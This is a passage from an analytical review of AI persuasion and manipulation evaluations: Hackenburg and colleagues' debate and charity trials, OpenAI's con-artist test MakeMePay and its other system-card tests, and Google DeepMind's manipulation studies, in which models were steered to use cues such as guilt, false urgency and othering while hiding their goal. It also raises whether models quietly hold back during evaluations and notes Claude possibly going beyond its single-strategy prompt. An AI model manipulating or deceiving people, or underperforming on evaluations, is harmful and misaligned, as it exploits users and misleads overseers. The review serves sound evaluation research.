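The new target is the average length the remaining messages must have for the final average to equal *E*. Suppose *E* is 50 words and the model has averaged 60 after half the conversations. The new target is (50 − 30) / 0.5, or 40 words. If the model overshoots again, the next target falls further. The method matters for interpreting restricted scores because it measures how closely the model followed a limit in its prompt, rather than assuming that it complied.

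The opponents in Study 2 were 43 of the debaters, who had returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and saw how the researchers had prompted it and what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Coaching raised their score by 1.0 pp, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The uncapped AI still led them by 4.1 pp, while the capped AI's lead was 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6).

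Participants' ratings suggest why. On a 100-point scale, they rated the AI about 12 points lower under the cap for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood were only 6 or 7 points lower, and they found the AI more human.

The capped AI tied with the debaters while also having to follow the information strategy, so the tie does not show that AI is no better than a skilled person at equal speed. The information strategy depends on getting a lot of material into the conversation, which is hard to do in short messages. With 50 words a turn, a personal story or a well-chosen question might have worked better. The researchers chose the strategy for its performance without a cap and did not look for the best strategy with one. The tie is therefore a lower bound on how persuasive a capped AI can be, and the two restrictions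 together probably made the AI less persuasive than the cap alone would have.

Whether an uncapped or a capped score is more relevant depends on the threat. A campaign running an openly labelled chatbot has no reason to slow it down. Someone using an AI to pose as a human in a messaging app would have to slow its replies, because their speed would otherwise reveal that it is an AI.

### Counting claims and counting accurate claims

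The cap reduced both the score and the number of checkable claims. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. In the current version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the average number of checkable claims in a group's conversations explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

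This appears to mean that false claims helped. If they had no effect, counting only accurate claims should have predicted the effect at least as well as counting all claims. A false statistic may have worked the same way as a true one.

The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it uses averages for a small number of groups. The two counts rise and fall together across those groups, so one unusual model could produce a gap of this size. The groups also differed in many ways besides accuracy. In the *Levers* data, which had many more conversations, extra inaccurate claims showed no benefit once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Both results fit the idea that the number of claims matters most and that listeners mostly fail to notice whether a claim is true. If so, a truthfulness rule would make a model only slightly less persuasive wherever it can replace a false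 claim with a true one.

On average, some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The models were therefore not uniformly truthful, regardless of any instructions about accuracy in their prompt, and the pooled score cannot be read as the effect of honest argument.

### One method for raising money

For the donation trial, Study 4, the researchers switched to an impact-efficacy prompt and told Claude Opus 4.6 to use no other method. The model competed to raise money for Save the Children against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 2016 to 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

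Claude increased donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6, or about 21p and 7p per person. The June version of the paper reported smaller increases of 17.2 points for Claude and 6.4 for the canvassers. The lower end of Claude's confidence interval changed more between versions than the estimate did, rising from 11.3 points in June to 16.6 in the current version.

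A follow-up about four and a half months later found no detectable effect. By contrast, more than a third of the effect on opinions in the 2025 experiments remained after a month. A short-lived effect is a serious limitation for a charity that wants regular donors, but it barely reduces the concern about fraud, because a fraudster needs the money only once.

Prescribing a strategy probably lowered this score somewhat. For petition signatures, the impact-efficacy prompt ranked behind the combined prompt, implementation intentions and commitment escalation. If donations behave like signatures, letting Claude choose among all the methods would have raised the score by perhaps a few points. This is a guess based on a different outcome, and the trial had no second AI prompt to test it against.

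It is also unclear how well the prompt confined Claude to the prescribed strategy. Participants rated their partner on seven mechanisms of persuasion, and in the June version Hackenburg and colleagues report that Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, including the six its prompt did not mention. Its largest lead was 15.0 points, for helping people plan how to act, compared with 10.3 points for impact efficacy, the one method it was supposed to use.

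Claude may have gone beyond its instructions by ending a set of facts with a specific suggestion about what to give, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated it highly on everything. If the first explanation is right, the label "single strategy" describes the prompt better than it describes the conversations, and the restriction was looser than it looks. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, so someone would have to read the transcripts and code the tactics in them.

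### Where the papers disclose the limits

The researchers disclose a good deal, but a reader has to look in several places. In the abstract of the expert comparison, they state that they held one AI to human speed and human-length messages. They don't mention the single donation strategy until the main text, where they also describe the information prompt for Studies 1 to 3. The exact prompts are in a supplementary appendix. Outsiders can recalculate the effects from the shared data and analysis code, but they can do little to check which tactics produced them because the researchers share only 24 of the transcripts.

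This arrangement is understandable, because the cap was a finding that explained why the AI won, whereas the donation strategy was part of the set-up. The researchers also chose that strategy to make the AI effective, so they had little reason to see it as a handicap. But someone who reads only the abstract will learn that an AI raised far more money than professionals, and not that it was instructed to use one method. That reader could easily take the result as the most an AI can do.

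In the abstract of the petition paper, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise mention the eight strategies but not the instruction to hide persuasive intent, which appears in the methods section. They also make the design harder to follow by mistakenly describing all eight strategies as outperforming issue information, the strategy that works best on attitudes, even though it is one of the eight. The full prompts are again in an appendix, and the data and code are public.

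Neither main text mentions a rule about false claims or an instruction to be honest. Such a rule may still have applied, since a single line in an appended prompt could make any of these scores a truthful-only result. Asking for "facts" doesn't settle the question either, as the accuracy figures from the *Levers* experiments showed. Readers have to check the prompts to classify the 21.3 pp or 23.7 pp figure. One sentence in each methods section about what the models were allowed to claim would make that check unnecessary.

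### Whether harsher tactics would raise more money

All this assumes that the excluded tactics might have made the appeals more persuasive. For donations, it is reasonable to think the harsher ones would not have, because people who feel pressured often resist and a charity appeal is easy to refuse.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) offers the most direct evidence. The researchers studied PersuasionForGood, a set of 1,017 online conversations in which one human crowd worker tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to Save the Children. They used three language models to label each of the persuaders' 10,600 messages as one of 41 strategies or as ordinary conversation, and then compared donation rates.

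Guilt was the only strategy with a significant link to lower giving. People donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations that contained a guilt appeal and in 56.0% of the rest. The three models that labelled the messages often disagreed about which ones counted as guilt, and all three flagged the same conversation only 16 times. But the gap was about 23 points with each model's labels, so a labelling error is unlikely to explain it.

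The association between guilt and lower donation rates does not establish cause, because a persuader may turn to guilt after the other person has started to refuse. The timing suggests this happened, since only 15.6% donated when guilt first appeared late in the conversation, compared with 34.3% when it appeared in the middle and 45.9% when it came early. Early guilt is the fairest test because resistance has had less time to show, and the donation rate in those conversations did not differ significantly from the no-guilt rate. With just 37 such conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 62%. Guilt may well put donors off, but these data are also compatible with it having little effect of its own.

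Petrova and colleagues also adjusted for how positive and interested the other person seemed, and guilt still predicted lower giving. Because the adjustment uses reactions from the whole conversation, it may remove part of the harm that guilt did. It may also miss reluctance that people felt but did not express.

The petition experiment gives better evidence of causation because the researchers assigned the strategies at random. Two of the strategies, moral outrage and anticipated regret, relied on uncomfortable emotions. Both produced slightly fewer signatures than helping people make a plan. So emotional pressure had no obvious advantage, at least in a polite conversation with a stranger who could leave.

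Neither dataset contains much harsh persuasion. Threats, pressure and false urgency together made up 0.2% of the messages in PersuasionForGood, and outright trickery was even rarer. Together, the strategy labels predicted very little about who donated. Petrova and colleagues found a pseudo-R², a measure of how much the labels improve prediction, of about 0.015, where 0 means no improvement. However, most conversations mixed four or five strategies, so a label that records only whether a strategy appeared somewhere in the conversation is a crude measure.

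Even solid proof that guilt backfires on average would not lower the maximum, because a persuader can use guilt only on people it works on. It would only make it less likely that a permissive test would show a large gain from guilt.

A rule against deception about facts, by contrast, would take away one version of reciprocity, the strategy most reliably linked to higher giving in the same conversations. Reciprocity appeared in 72 conversations, 72.2% of which ended in a donation. In Petrova and colleagues' example, the persuader promises to match the other person's gift. A crowd worker with earnings can make that promise honestly, but a chatbot with no money can't unless someone has agreed to pay. Here too, the persuader may have made the offer because the other person already seemed willing.

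The impact-efficacy strategy relies on concrete figures for what a donation achieves. It has an equally obvious dishonest version, in which the model invents figures that make each pound sound more effective than it is. Study 4 had no arm that tested this, so guilt is the wrong tactic for judging how far the 21.3 pp figure falls short of the maximum. The more useful comparison would keep the same strategy, model and charity, and vary only whether the figures had to be true.

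## Simulated donation and opinion tests in system cards

Unlike the charity trial, OpenAI's MakeMePay test covers fraud, though only between models. One model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of another. OpenAI reported MakeMePay scores in several system cards, along with results from two other tests, MakeMeSay and ChangeMyView, until it changed its approach to persuasion in April 2025. Newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested, so the scores are out of date, but they are still useful examples of how much readers can learn from a system card about the tactics open to a model.

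### How MakeMePay works

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) paraphrases each player's instructions. The model under test is told to act as a successful con artist talking to someone who has been awarded money, and to manipulate that person into making a payment. The other model, called the mark, is given $100 and advised to be rational about how to use it. The two models then chat, and the mark may hand over some or all of the money. GPT-4o played the mark throughout, and OpenAI collected 1,000 conversations for each comparison.

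The first score is the share of conversations in which the mark paid anything. The second is the total amount paid, as a share of the $100,000 that 1,000 marks could have paid. A con artist that gets $5 from every mark scores 100% on the first and 5% on the second, while one that gets the full $100 from every tenth mark scores 10% on both.

The code for the test is public, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay* documents an adapted version that works with models from any developer. By default, a conversation lasts at most 15 turns and neither side can withdraw. The tester can choose one of three prompts for the mark. The default prompt makes the mark cautious and rational, much like the one in OpenAI's description. A "guarded" prompt warns the mark that the other person will try to deceive it and tells it not to give money away for any reason. A "generous" prompt gives it the goal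 of giving the money away as soon as possible. A payment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt the mark received.

Neither OpenAI's description nor the institute's documentation mentions a forbidden tactic, and the con-artist role invites deception, so MakeMePay as described is a permissive condition. But both documents only summarise the con artist's instructions, and a summary could omit a rule against some tactic. Confirming that there is no such rule requires reading the full prompt in the code.

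The UK AI Security Institute also lists some measurements from the original test that its own version lacks, including counts of how often the con artist and the mark broke character. The con artist's count would help readers interpret a score, because a model that drops the role has probably stopped trying to get the money. OpenAI's cards list only the two payment measures, so readers can't tell the conversations in which the model tried and failed from those in which it dropped the role.

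### MakeMeSay and ChangeMyView

In MakeMeSay, one model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate" or "exhausted", and tries to get a second model to say it in conversation. The second model is not told about the game until the end, when it gets a chance to guess the codeword. The first model wins only if the second model said the codeword and fails to guess it. The first model breaks the rules if it says the codeword before the second model does.

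This is an explicit tactic restriction, since the model can't use the word itself and has to avoid suspicion. It is part of the task's definition, unlike a truthfulness rule that testers add to an existing task. A model can still lose many games by breaking it. The UK AI Security Institute's *MakeMeSay* reports a trial run of 20 games in which GPT-4o won 35% and broke the codeword rule in another 20%. In OpenAI's own test of about 1,600 games, GPT-4o won 30%. The two win rates are compatible, but the trial run is a weak check on OpenAI's result because, with only 20 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%.

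According to OpenAI, one advantage of the game is that it measures an ability relevant to persuasive harm without triggering any model policies, because asking a model to play a game is not against the rules. This should reduce refusals, but it also makes the task less realistic. A model might be good at steering small talk toward a harmless word like "crate" but poor at persuading people to hand over their savings.

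ChangeMyView uses posts from a Reddit forum of the same name, where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI collected posts with persuasive human replies and prompted its models to write their own replies. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The score, which OpenAI calls a percentile, is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one.

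ChangeMyView measures how persuasive a reply looks to a third party, because the evaluators did not write the posts and nobody measured whether their own opinions changed. The percentile also does not show the size of any advantage. If every AI reply were slightly more persuasive than every human one, the model would score 100%, even if its replies changed hardly any more minds.

OpenAI says it prompted the models to persuade the original poster but doesn't give the prompt's wording, so readers can't tell whether the models had to be accurate or could invent a source or a personal history. Readers also don't know the evaluators' rubric, so they can't judge whether an invented statistic would have gained or lost marks.

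### What the cards reported

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, reports experiments that measured changes in people's opinions. For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI material was more persuasive in three of twelve cases, but not overall. For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips.

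OpenAI rated the voice version as low risk and said the text version "marginally" crossed into medium. The model's overall rating matched its highest-risk category, and the other three categories were low, so this narrow result made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. Samadi (2026) argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that a category such as "Medium" is repeated more easily than the qualification attached to it. The persuasion section also doesn't describe GPT-4o's instructions, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI required accuracy, permitted invention or left the matter open.

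Four months later, OpenAI described four tests in the o1 card, none of which measured changes in people's opinions. Besides MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and ChangeMyView, it had people compare pairs of short political messages and pick the more persuasive one. OpenAI used several prompts for this test and named some of the strategies in them: disparagement, sarcasm, aiming to go viral, and logic and reasoning. This is the clearest account of permitted tactics in any of these cards, but it is incomplete because disparagement may or may not include false accusations.

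The political test also clearly shows a restriction that comes from safety training. OpenAI tested a "pre-mitigation" version of o1, in effect a helpful-only model, and people preferred its messages to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time. OpenAI left the finished version out of the results because it refused to write political persuasion, which was better than scoring its refusals as zero.

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* covers a model that searches the web and writes long reports, and the *GPT-4.5 System Card* followed. The table gives scores for the three tests given to both o1 and at least one of these models. The o1 figures are for the finished version, and the MakeMeSay figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's summary of OpenAI's results.

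| Model | ChangeMyView | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | MakeMePay: share of the money obtained | MakeMeSay: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 80th to 90th percentile | 27% | 4% | 40% |
| Deep research | 80th to 90th percentile | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | Not listed | 57% | Below 21% | 72% |

Which model looks most manipulative depends on the measure. GPT-4.5 got payments most often, but deep research got the most money. If the two deep research figures come from the same conversations, its successful attempts brought in about $58 each, compared with less than $37 for GPT-4.5 and about $15 for o1. In MakeMeSay, deep research did worse than the older GPT-4o.

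OpenAI read GPT-4.5's conversations and found that its payment rate was high because it had started asking for very small sums, such as two or three dollars out of the hundred. According to OpenAI's summary, the con artist's goal is to get a payment, and a small request achieves that. GPT-4.5 might have obtained more money if the prompt had told it to get as much as possible.

### What readers could learn about tactics

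The next table shows what OpenAI disclosed about tactics in the persuasion sections of these cards and, in the last column, what it left unstated. An omission is not evidence that a restriction existed.

| Test | Whose response counts | Disclosed about tactics | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys (GPT-4o) | Survey participants | Nothing | The model's instructions |
| Political messages (o1) | Human raters | Several strategies, including disparagement and sarcasm | Any rule about false claims |
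| ChangeMyView (o1, deep research) | Human raters | An instruction to persuade the poster | The wording, and any rule about false claims |
| MakeMePay (o1, deep research, GPT-4.5) | GPT-4o | A con-artist role and the goal of manipulating the mark | The full prompt, and whether it bars any tactic |
| MakeMeSay (o1, deep research, GPT-4.5) | GPT-4o | A ban on saying the codeword first, and the need to avoid suspicion | Any other limits |

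MakeMePay is the most open of these tests: its summary states that deception is welcome, and its code is public. The two tests with human raters are closer to real persuasion because MakeMePay's audience is artificial, but their rules are less clear. These tests therefore don't clearly show what an OpenAI model of that period could do to a person with no limits on its tactics.

OpenAI does disclose one other limit clearly. It ran deep research without web browsing in both MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, reasoning that a conversation doesn't require the model to look anything up. That is true of these tests, but a real con artist with web access could look up the victim's employer or a plausible charity. The restriction probably mattered little against a simulated target, about whom there was nothing to look up, but it would matter more against a person. Readers can judge its effect because OpenAI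 stated both the limit and the reason for it.

### Whether the model was doing its best

Permitting a tactic in the prompt is of limited use if safety training stops the model from using it. In the o1 card, OpenAI reported MakeMePay results with and without that training. The finished versions of o1-mini and o1-preview, two smaller or earlier models, got significantly fewer payments and less money than the pre-mitigation versions. The finished version of o1 got payments more often than the pre-mitigation version (27% of conversations versus 24%) but collected less of the money (4% versus 5%). With 1,000 conversations per version, the 3-point gap in payment rate could easily be chance.

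Safety training made a clear difference to two models but not to a third from the same family, which is a good reason to test every new model both before and after mitigation. In the deep research card, however, OpenAI left the pre-mitigation version out of all three persuasion tests. It explained that the model did not refuse these tasks, so the production version already represented the "maximum capability elicitation".

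The conspiracy experiments give this reasoning some support, since removing GPT-4o's refusals made little difference there. But a model can accept a task and still hold back, for instance by asking politely for the money and taking no for an answer, which a count of refusals would miss. Sherwood News's account of an o1 system card suggests that this may happen. It gives o1 a MakeMeSay win rate of about 50% before mitigation and 40% after, although OpenAI had said that the game triggers no model policies. Other differences between the two versions could also explain the gap. Testing the versions of deep research from before and after mitigation on MakeMePay would have been a more direct check than the absence of refusals.

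The phrase "maximum capability elicitation" also conflicts with a caution in the same persuasion section, where OpenAI says the results are likely lower bounds because better elicitation could raise them substantially. The two statements are consistent only if "maximum" means the better of the two versions OpenAI had available. The caution is more credible, since the card mentions no search for the best con-artist prompt or extra training in persuasion.

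In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI repeats the caution without the word "maximum". It also says it left the pre-mitigation version out of MakeMeSay because there were no refusals. In its text on MakeMePay, OpenAI doesn't specify which version played the con artist, so readers can't be sure whether the 57% comes from a model with safety training.

OpenAI used the tests to decide how dangerous a model was, and concluded that o1 did not reach the high-risk threshold for persuasion. A low score supports such a claim about what a model can't do only if the testers have good evidence that they drew out most of its ability. OpenAI's pre-mitigation runs were a step towards such evidence, but it had dropped them from the persuasion tests by the time of the deep research card.

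### When the victim is a model

OpenAI's system cards identify GPT-4o as the target in MakeMePay, but people repeat the score without that detail and can easily take it as a measure of how well a model manipulates humans. The cards list the test under "manipulation" and MakeMeSay under "social engineering", both terms that normally describe something done to people. After the GPT-4.5 results, the blogger Schmalbach warned readers that they might be talking to "the world's most sophisticated con artist", one that knows how much to ask for without arousing suspicion. OpenAI had observed the model's small requests only in conversations with GPT-4o.

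OpenAI labels MakeMePay and MakeMeSay "contextual" and does not claim that the simulated scores carry over to people. In the deep research and GPT-4.5 system cards, it says that real-world risk also depends on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. It notes that the influence operations it has detected often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a single simulated conversation cannot reproduce.

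Even so, OpenAI relied heavily on the simulated scores. MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are the only persuasion tests in the GPT-4.5 card, although OpenAI defines persuasion risk in the same section as convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. It rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk without reporting any results from persuasion tests on people. This makes Schmalbach's mistake easier to understand.

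The lower-bound argument applies only to the audience in the test. A rate of 57% shows that GPT-4.5 can get money from this version of GPT-4o, with this prompt, at least about that often. People might pay far less often, because they have earned their money and have heard of scams. They might also pay more often, because a real victim can be lonely, frightened or in a hurry, and GPT-4o's prompt includes none of these conditions. The score is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on how often people would pay.

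The cards also do not include a control condition. GPT-4o might give a few dollars to almost anyone who mentions needing them, in which case part of the 57% reflects its readiness to donate rather than the con-artist model's skill. Conversations with a partner that did not try to get money, or asked for it only once, would provide a baseline.

MakeMePay's ranking of models could still give an early and cheap warning, even though its percentages mean little, if models that are better at manipulating GPT-4o are also better at manipulating people. Testing the same models on GPT-4o and on people would settle whether they are. The evidence so far is discouraging. Dementaviciute and colleagues found little agreement even among simulated persuasion tests, and in OpenAI's own results deep research ranks first for money obtained in MakeMePay but below GPT-4o in MakeMeSay.

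### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI ran these tests under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which dangerous abilities to monitor and what safeguards they require. In the first (beta) version, OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It rated each from low to critical. At the time of the GPT-4o card, OpenAI would not release a model rated high in any category until safeguards had lowered that rating to medium.

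OpenAI's second *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took effect on 15 April 2025, does not include persuasion in either of its two lists of capabilities. The first list has three tracked categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The second covers abilities that need more research before OpenAI can track them, such as long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests.

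Under the new version, a risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, tests that closely track the potential for it, and a realistic threat severe enough to count. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

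OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers persuasion in a single bullet point. OpenAI planned to handle it through the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI did not specify there which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It may fail the severity criterion, because even a large fraud would fall far below the bar. It may also fail the requirement for good tests, since OpenAI had already written in two system cards that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion.

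In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi criticized the change, objecting that persuasion had disappeared even from the research list. He called its inclusion one of the strengths of the first version, which comparable frameworks at other labs lacked. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral in Fortune (2025), suggesting that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its existing rules on model development and use.

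Zvi's point about the research list is hard to answer. OpenAI had a reasonable case that its persuasion tests were too weak to support a release decision. But the research list is for risks that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously, so weak tests seem like a reason to put persuasion on it. OpenAI may have had other grounds for leaving persuasion off, such as the severity bar, though the list is also for abilities that don't meet all five criteria.

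Usage rules also serve a different purpose from tests. A ban on political campaigning limits what customers may do with a product, and safety training can enforce part of it. OpenAI's deep research card lists a new refusal behaviour for political persuasion tasks among its safeguards. Such a safeguard may protect the public, but it also imposes a tactic restriction on outside tests of the released model. If outside testers found a new model less persuasive about politics than an old one, refusals might explain the difference.

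Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's policies in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements including California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that system-level measures such as monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand.

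This argument is fair for influence operations, whose success depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which OpenAI can observe on its own platform but can't easily simulate. It is less convincing for a fraud that takes one conversation, because the victim may already have paid by the time monitoring detects it. Monitoring also records only what people do with the released model, under whatever limits its safety training imposes. OpenAI would still have to test the model to find out how persuasive it would be without those limits.

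## Google DeepMind's manipulation studies with human participants

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind tested its models on people, unlike OpenAI's MakeMePay, which used a model as the victim.

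### A capability level for manipulation

For each severe risk, Google DeepMind defines at least one "critical capability level". A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable consequence. According to a footnote in the April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the harm must go beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and expects to revise it.

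Google DeepMind's framework also sets an alert threshold, which should give warning before a later model reaches the level. If a model hasn't reached the level, Google DeepMind treats its risk in that area as acceptable. That decision depends on the most a model can do, but a test on people gives only a lower bound on this. An early alert leaves some room for error, but readers can't judge whether it leaves enough because the framework's entry for manipulation contains no number. There may not be a single number to publish, since alert thresholds can draw on expert assessments as well as test results.

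### The Gemini 3 Pro experiment

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the first detailed results, from an experiment with 610 people in the UK. In the adversarial condition, which had 421 participants, the researchers told the model to persuade each person to adopt a particular position and gave it a set of manipulative mechanisms. The condition was permissive because the model could choose whether to use them. The 189 people in the control condition read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position.

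Participants rated their opinion before and after the conversation or the cards. The researchers also recorded whether people were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition on the topic. They compared the two groups using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people with that outcome divided by the number without it, so if 20% of card readers changed their minds, their odds would be 0.25.

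Gemini 3 Pro was significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures. It did not differ significantly from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind says the results did not come near the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the highest odds ratio for belief change as 3.6 for both Gemini 3 Pro and its successor. With that ratio, a 20% rate of belief change among flashcard readers would correspond to about 47% among people who talked to the model, and a 50% rate to about 78%. That is a large effect for one conversation, so the threshold must allow a good deal of influence.

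Google DeepMind found no significant difference between the two Gemini models, but the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Google DeepMind gives 610 as the total number of participants, but the caption to its results chart gives 421 and 189 "for each model", so it is unclear whether the two models shared the 421 people. If they did, and each talked to half of them, the experiment could have reliably detected only a gap of at least about 14 percentage points on an outcome that half the participants showed. With 421 people per model, the figure would be about 10 points.

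Google DeepMind measured propensity separately, using the experiment's transcripts and conversations with a simulated user. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when instructed only to help the simulated user reach a decision. Google DeepMind found no evidence that this made Gemini 3 Pro more effective, and relied mainly on the efficacy results to judge whether the model was near the critical level.

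### What the safety report leaves out

In the safety report, Google DeepMind discloses that the model had a persuasive goal and that manipulation was optional. It also cites a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues as the source of the mechanisms. It doesn't print the prompt, list the mechanisms it offered or give the value of the alert threshold.

Two other omissions in the manipulation section make the score harder to interpret. Google DeepMind doesn't specify whether the model was allowed to make false claims. The word "adversarial" may suggest that it was, but a model could be allowed to use guilt or social pressure and still be required to make only true claims. Google DeepMind also says it tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro, but not whether any of them had reduced safety training. If none did, the model may have avoided some of the mechanisms available to it.

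### Two ways of steering the model

Akbulut and colleagues filled some of these gaps in March 2026 with a much larger study of Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In each experiment, about a third of participants read one-sided cards, and the rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with a model given one of two sets of instructions.

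The tasks had a common structure:

- In the policy task, people discussed a national issue such as live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and give up part of a bonus as a donation.
- In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and invest a small real bonus.
- In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could then ask to see a health adviser and trade part of their bonus for a trial supply.

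The model had a hidden goal under both explicit and non-explicit steering. Explicit steering also prompted it to use specific manipulative cues, while non-explicit steering prohibited it from deceiving or inventing misinformation. Non-explicit steering therefore resembles a truthful-only condition, except that the model still had to conceal its goal.

Akbulut and colleagues don't say whether the ban on deception and invention also applied under explicit steering. The comparison isolates the instruction to manipulate only if it did. Otherwise, the two conditions also differ in honesty, and nobody can separate the effects. The researchers counted manipulative cues but not false claims, so their results can't settle whether the ban applied.

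It is also unclear how closely explicit steering matches the adversarial condition in the safety report. Akbulut and colleagues say they give more detail on the methods behind the published Gemini 3 Pro results, but they describe a model prompted to use the cues, while in the safety report the mechanisms are optional. The two descriptions may refer to the same prompt. If they don't, the difference matters because a model required to use a tactic may use it where it doesn't fit.

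### Counting the cues

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means setting the person against another group or unfairly blaming it
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news media or other people
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

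These are probably also the cues that the explicit prompt told the model to use, but the paper doesn't include the prompt's wording.

The rates of 30.3% under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering come from a second language model, which judged whether each response in the policy experiments contained a cue. The judge agreed with expert labels 94.8% of the time on clear cases, but its accuracy against two human raters was only 57.3% on a set made up largely of borderline examples. Experts also agreed with it only slightly more than chance, though they agreed even less with ordinary raters. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but an error common to both conditions is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

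Counting cues by response may also overstate how different the two conditions felt to participants. If cues occurred independently, a conversation with five responses would have about an 84% chance of containing at least one cue under explicit steering and a 37% chance under non-explicit steering. Both figures are likely too high because cues probably cluster in some conversations, but many people in the non-explicit condition may still have encountered manipulative cues.

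### Effects by domain

The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the side the model or cards supported and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Switched sides" covers people who started opposed.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
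|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
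| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy task, both versions of the model had larger effects than the cards on belief and petitions, but the small increase in donations was not significant. The model had its largest effects in finance, including a significant increase in the number of people who invested their bonus. In health, it had no detectable effect on behaviour, and only the explicitly steered model persuaded significantly more people than the cards to switch sides.

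In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) wrote that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but after talking to the explicitly steered model, 59% of eligible participants strengthened their belief in the health task, compared with 49% in finance. The odds ratio was lower in health (1.04) than in finance (4.76) mainly because the health cards were so persuasive on their own. Using the odds ratios to measure how far the model can move people would therefore rank these two results in the wrong order.

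The finance result has an odds ratio of 4.76 (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 6.21), which is higher than the maximum of 3.6 in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. This shows that the maximum depends heavily on which topic the testers choose. It doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold, because the two figures come from different samples and may not measure the same outcome. Without a threshold value, readers also can't tell how close 4.76 is to the threshold.

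### What the milder instructions cost

Explicit steering did at least slightly better than non-explicit steering on all twelve outcomes, but only three of the differences were significant: both belief outcomes in health and strengthened belief in finance. In the policy task, explicit steering led about 3 points more participants to switch sides, though the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of nearly 10. The safest conclusion is that explicit steering added little on average in this task, though a moderate benefit is possible.

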